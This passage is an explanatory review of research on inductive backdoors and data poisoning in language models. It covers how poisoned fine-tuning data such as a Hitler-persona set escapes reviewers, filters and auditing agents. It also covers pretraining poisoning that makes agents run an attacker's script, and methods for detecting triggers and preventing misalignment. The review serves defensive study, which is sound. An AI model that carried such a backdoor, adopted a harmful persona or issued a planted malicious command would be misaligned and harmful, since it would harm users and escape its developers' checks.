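Betley and colleagues did not test whether methods for detecting suspicious data would catch their datasets, leaving that to future work, and they evaluated no other defences. They also did not try a realistic attack, such as poisoning pre-training or part of a company's post-training, the stages that turn a pre-trained model into a product.

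The experiments did not test OpenAI's moderation checks either, because the checks were disabled. Evans believes some of the datasets would probably have passed anyway. This was not tested, but there is some evidence for it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used eight known attacks to fine-tune GPT models through OpenAI's service, and all eight got past the existing safeguards. Each training example looked harmless when judged separately. None of the eight was an inductive backdoor, though.

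### The Hitler dataset

The presidents experiment demonstrates a mechanism, but a model that talks like Zachary Taylor does no harm. In the Hitler experiment, the target persona is harmful, and the model that adopted it became broadly misaligned. This took only 90 biographical facts, none of them unique to Hitler.

In the version with a trigger, only these 90 examples had the distinctive format. The other 97% of the dataset was about 3,000 ordinary examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model wrote the answers in the ordinary examples itself, and that training on the 90 examples alone produced the persona even without the trigger. The ordinary examples therefore confined the persona to prompts in that format.

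A reviewer who read 100 of these examples at random would see about three of the Hitler facts on average. A liking for Wagner and two similar details would not raise much suspicion. But all 90 facts use the trigger format, so sorting the examples by format would group them together and should make their subject easy to guess. The prompting experiments of Berczi and colleagues suggest that a language model given the grouped examples would have a good chance of naming Hitler.

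### Auditing the whole dataset

Egler and colleagues tested a more thorough kind of review. Their auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. It could read the fine-tuning data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run tests of harmful behaviour. It then gave the training job a risk score. They ran the auditor 20 times on each of the eight attacks and each of five harmless fine-tunes.

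With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless jobs. It caught 23.1% with only the dataset and 1.4% with only the ability to question the models. The data were useful mainly because the auditor could use them to decide what to ask. In one backdoored model, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The auditor found the trigger in the data and then confirmed its effect.

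One of the attacks taught the model a cipher that made the harmful material unreadable. The auditor worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to write a new question that exposed the fine-tuned model. The presidents' code is simpler than that cipher, and an auditor that worked out the rule could write and try codes for every president, including the held-out ones. That is a reason for optimism, but the auditor could study the cipher in the data, and a rule based on less obvious background knowledge could be harder to spot. Egler and colleagues expect that triggers based on meaning might escape their auditor.

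Filters that judge examples one at a time do worse on poison that looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several, including a language model acting as a judge, on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 benign ones. The attack was different and was meant to extract private training data. Most filter configurations detected no poisoned examples, and the most promising one missed the majority.

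Testing only the suspicious part of a dataset can also mislead. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on 600 examples of archaic bird names, all with the name Michael in the prompt. The model gave 19th-century answers to only 8.1% of unrelated prompts that mentioned Michael. When they added 20,000 examples with other names and current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%. Their explanation is that the first dataset doesn't show whether the old-fashioned answers go with Michael or with questions about birds. The added examples settle this, because their bird questions don't mention Michael and have modern answers.

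So a developer who trained a test model on the 600 suspicious examples alone would have found little wrong with them. But the same test would have exposed the dataset of Hitler facts, which had a strong effect by itself.

### What dependence on the seed costs an attacker

Only some seeds produced the backdoors for held-out presidents. An attacker who poisons another developer's data does not choose the seed and may get only one training run. If that run does not produce the backdoors, the attacker could not tell from the data or the training loss. To find out, they would have to try the codes on the trained model, which requires access and may leave a record of strange prompts.

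Dependence on the seed is less of an obstacle for an attacker who trains and publishes a model than for one who poisons data that other developers train on, because the first attacker can test the model before releasing it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned models can each lead to malicious code running on a user's machine.

Variation between random seeds is a problem for defenders too. Suppose a poisoned dataset produces its inductive backdoor in 30% of training runs. A developer who trained three test models on it would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no backdoor in any of them, and the final run could still produce one.

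### Poisoning during pre-training

Conventional poisoning can work with a very small share of the data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's script when the trigger appeared.

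The largest model produced the malicious command on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", but on only 10.5% when the trigger was an odd string of characters. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. For instance, if each attempt had an 8% chance, about 93% of prompts would succeed at least once. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command.

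These results show that a conventional backdoor can survive extensive clean training, but the figures do not apply to the presidents experiment. The poisoned documents contained both the trigger and the malicious command, so the model only had to remember the connection between them. Hu and colleagues also tested file paths that were not in the poisoned documents, and these worked almost as well as the ones that were (92.0% against 92.2%, measured after the first stage of post-training). But the new paths contained the same word and set off the same command, whereas a held-out president's code requires the model to work out from the number which new behaviour to produce.

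Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether an attacker could plant more complex triggers, or behaviours that are not fixed strings, as durably. Their models went through the pre-training text once, while the successful presidents runs improved during a second pass through a fine-tuning dataset. Betley and colleagues do not report whether the presidents rule would survive further training on clean data.

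Because developers cannot guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. This defence does not depend on how the model acquired the backdoor, so it should also work against an inductive backdoor that makes the agent issue a dangerous command. It would be less useful against a harmful persona, which can do damage through conversation alone.

### Looking for backdoors in the trained model

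Betley and colleagues leave open whether methods that examine a trained model could detect inductive backdoors. Several groups published such methods in 2026, and some work without knowing the trigger. But the tests mostly cover triggers that were in the training data and unknown to the defender, rather than triggers that never appeared in the data.

One approach is to read the trigger from the model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared small backdoored models with their original versions and looked for words to which fine-tuning had made the early layers unusually sensitive. The top candidate was part of the real trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, an attacker who knew the method could defeat it. Every trigger phrase was also in the training data. The method considers only candidates made of letters, so it cannot currently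 identify a string of digits. Even without that restriction, there is no single trigger phrase to find in the presidents experiment, because the backdoor depends on the position of two digits.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked for the hidden behaviour instead. They compared a backdoored 4-billion-parameter model with its original and translated the differences into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method ranked a word naming the backdoor in the top ten. The researchers present this as a way to compare methods rather than to detect backdoors, because they knew which word to look for and a real auditor would not. No single method withstood both of the evasions they tried.

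The control models were trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones, so its results show what a model has learned to detect, but not whether it activates a backdoor.

An auditor looking for an inductive backdoor may only need to find the general subject of the fine-tuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's internal activity in ways that reveal the subject. Examining these changes in the presidents model might well point to presidents, and perhaps to numbers. This would not give the auditor Taylor's code, but it would show what to investigate.

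Other methods look for suspicious prompts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts that trigger it. They also differ more than usual on related prompts, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can still get close to it. One of their test models responded to gushing praise of Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort, and the difference was also somewhat larger than normal on prompts that merely mentioned the books.

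*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) comes closer to testing an unseen trigger. The trigger was a citation of an internet standard, and the detector tried 21 possible prompt openings, including the trigger. The detector worked just as well when the researchers removed the trigger from the list, because five similar citations remained. Removing those too left a weaker signal. However, the model had been trained on the trigger, which was missing only from the detector's list.

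None of these tests used an inductive backdoor, so it is not known how well the methods would work on one. The presidents model would probably be an easy case for any method that relies on similar prompts, since the trained codes look just like the held-out ones. If the training data covered ten presidents, one random eight-digit string in ten would contain one of their numbers in the right place. Assuming that the string alone triggers the persona, a tester who tried 30 such strings would have a 96% chance of triggering it at least once. But the tester would first have to think of trying eight-digit strings. The Terminator model is harder to catch this way, because its trigger is an ordinary year and the behaviour in its training data is benevolent.

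Defenders can also try to detect a backdoor when it fires. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors how well a second, "draft" model predicts the main model's output, and treats poor agreement as a warning. For backdoors that almost always fired, it missed at most 0.3% of triggered prompts. The method is less reliable for backdoors that fire only some of the time, because it has nothing to detect when the model behaves normally. The Terminator model has this kind of backdoor, since it only sometimes answered as the villain.

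### Inoculation prompting

Betley and colleagues did not try to prevent the misalignment that their datasets caused, but they expect inoculation prompting would help. In this technique, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. Because the instruction already accounts for the trait in the training answers, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt the trait in general.

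*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the technique reduced the broad misalignment caused by cheating on training tasks by 75–90%. But the developer has to know which trait to name, and Betley and colleagues expect that to be difficult in practice. For the presidents, the instruction would have to describe the code or at least tell the model to act like a president, and somebody who knew enough to write it could delete the examples instead.

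Their doubt is less serious when the unwanted trait is broad. Riché and colleagues tested both general instructions for misalignment and instructions written for a particular dataset. A general instruction to behave like a villain might cover a Hitler persona even if nobody had recognized Hitler in the data, although nobody appears to have tried this on the 90 facts. Such an instruction would not help with a harmless or merely odd persona.

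Inoculation can also create a backdoor, because the prompt meant to contain a behaviour can become a trigger for it. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating that carried an inoculation prompt, mixed with normal answers that did not. With the inoculation prompt, 15.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the original model. With a normal prompt, fine-tuning hardly changed the rate.

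Riché and colleagues propose replacing the instruction with an adapter, a small set of weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. The developer attaches it during fine-tuning and discards it afterwards. In their tests, the basic version left fewer and weaker accidental backdoors than inoculation prompting, and it also worked for traits that no prompt could bring out. But the developer must train the adapter on examples of the trait, so this method also depends on knowing what to prevent.

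Repairing the model afterwards may require less foresight. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a small amount of further fine-tuning, even on data unrelated to the original cause, could reverse broad misalignment. With a hidden backdoor, however, it is hard to check whether the repair has worked. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training on harmless data removed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the original training material. A developer who does not know the trigger could easily test only ordinary prompts and conclude that the model was safe.
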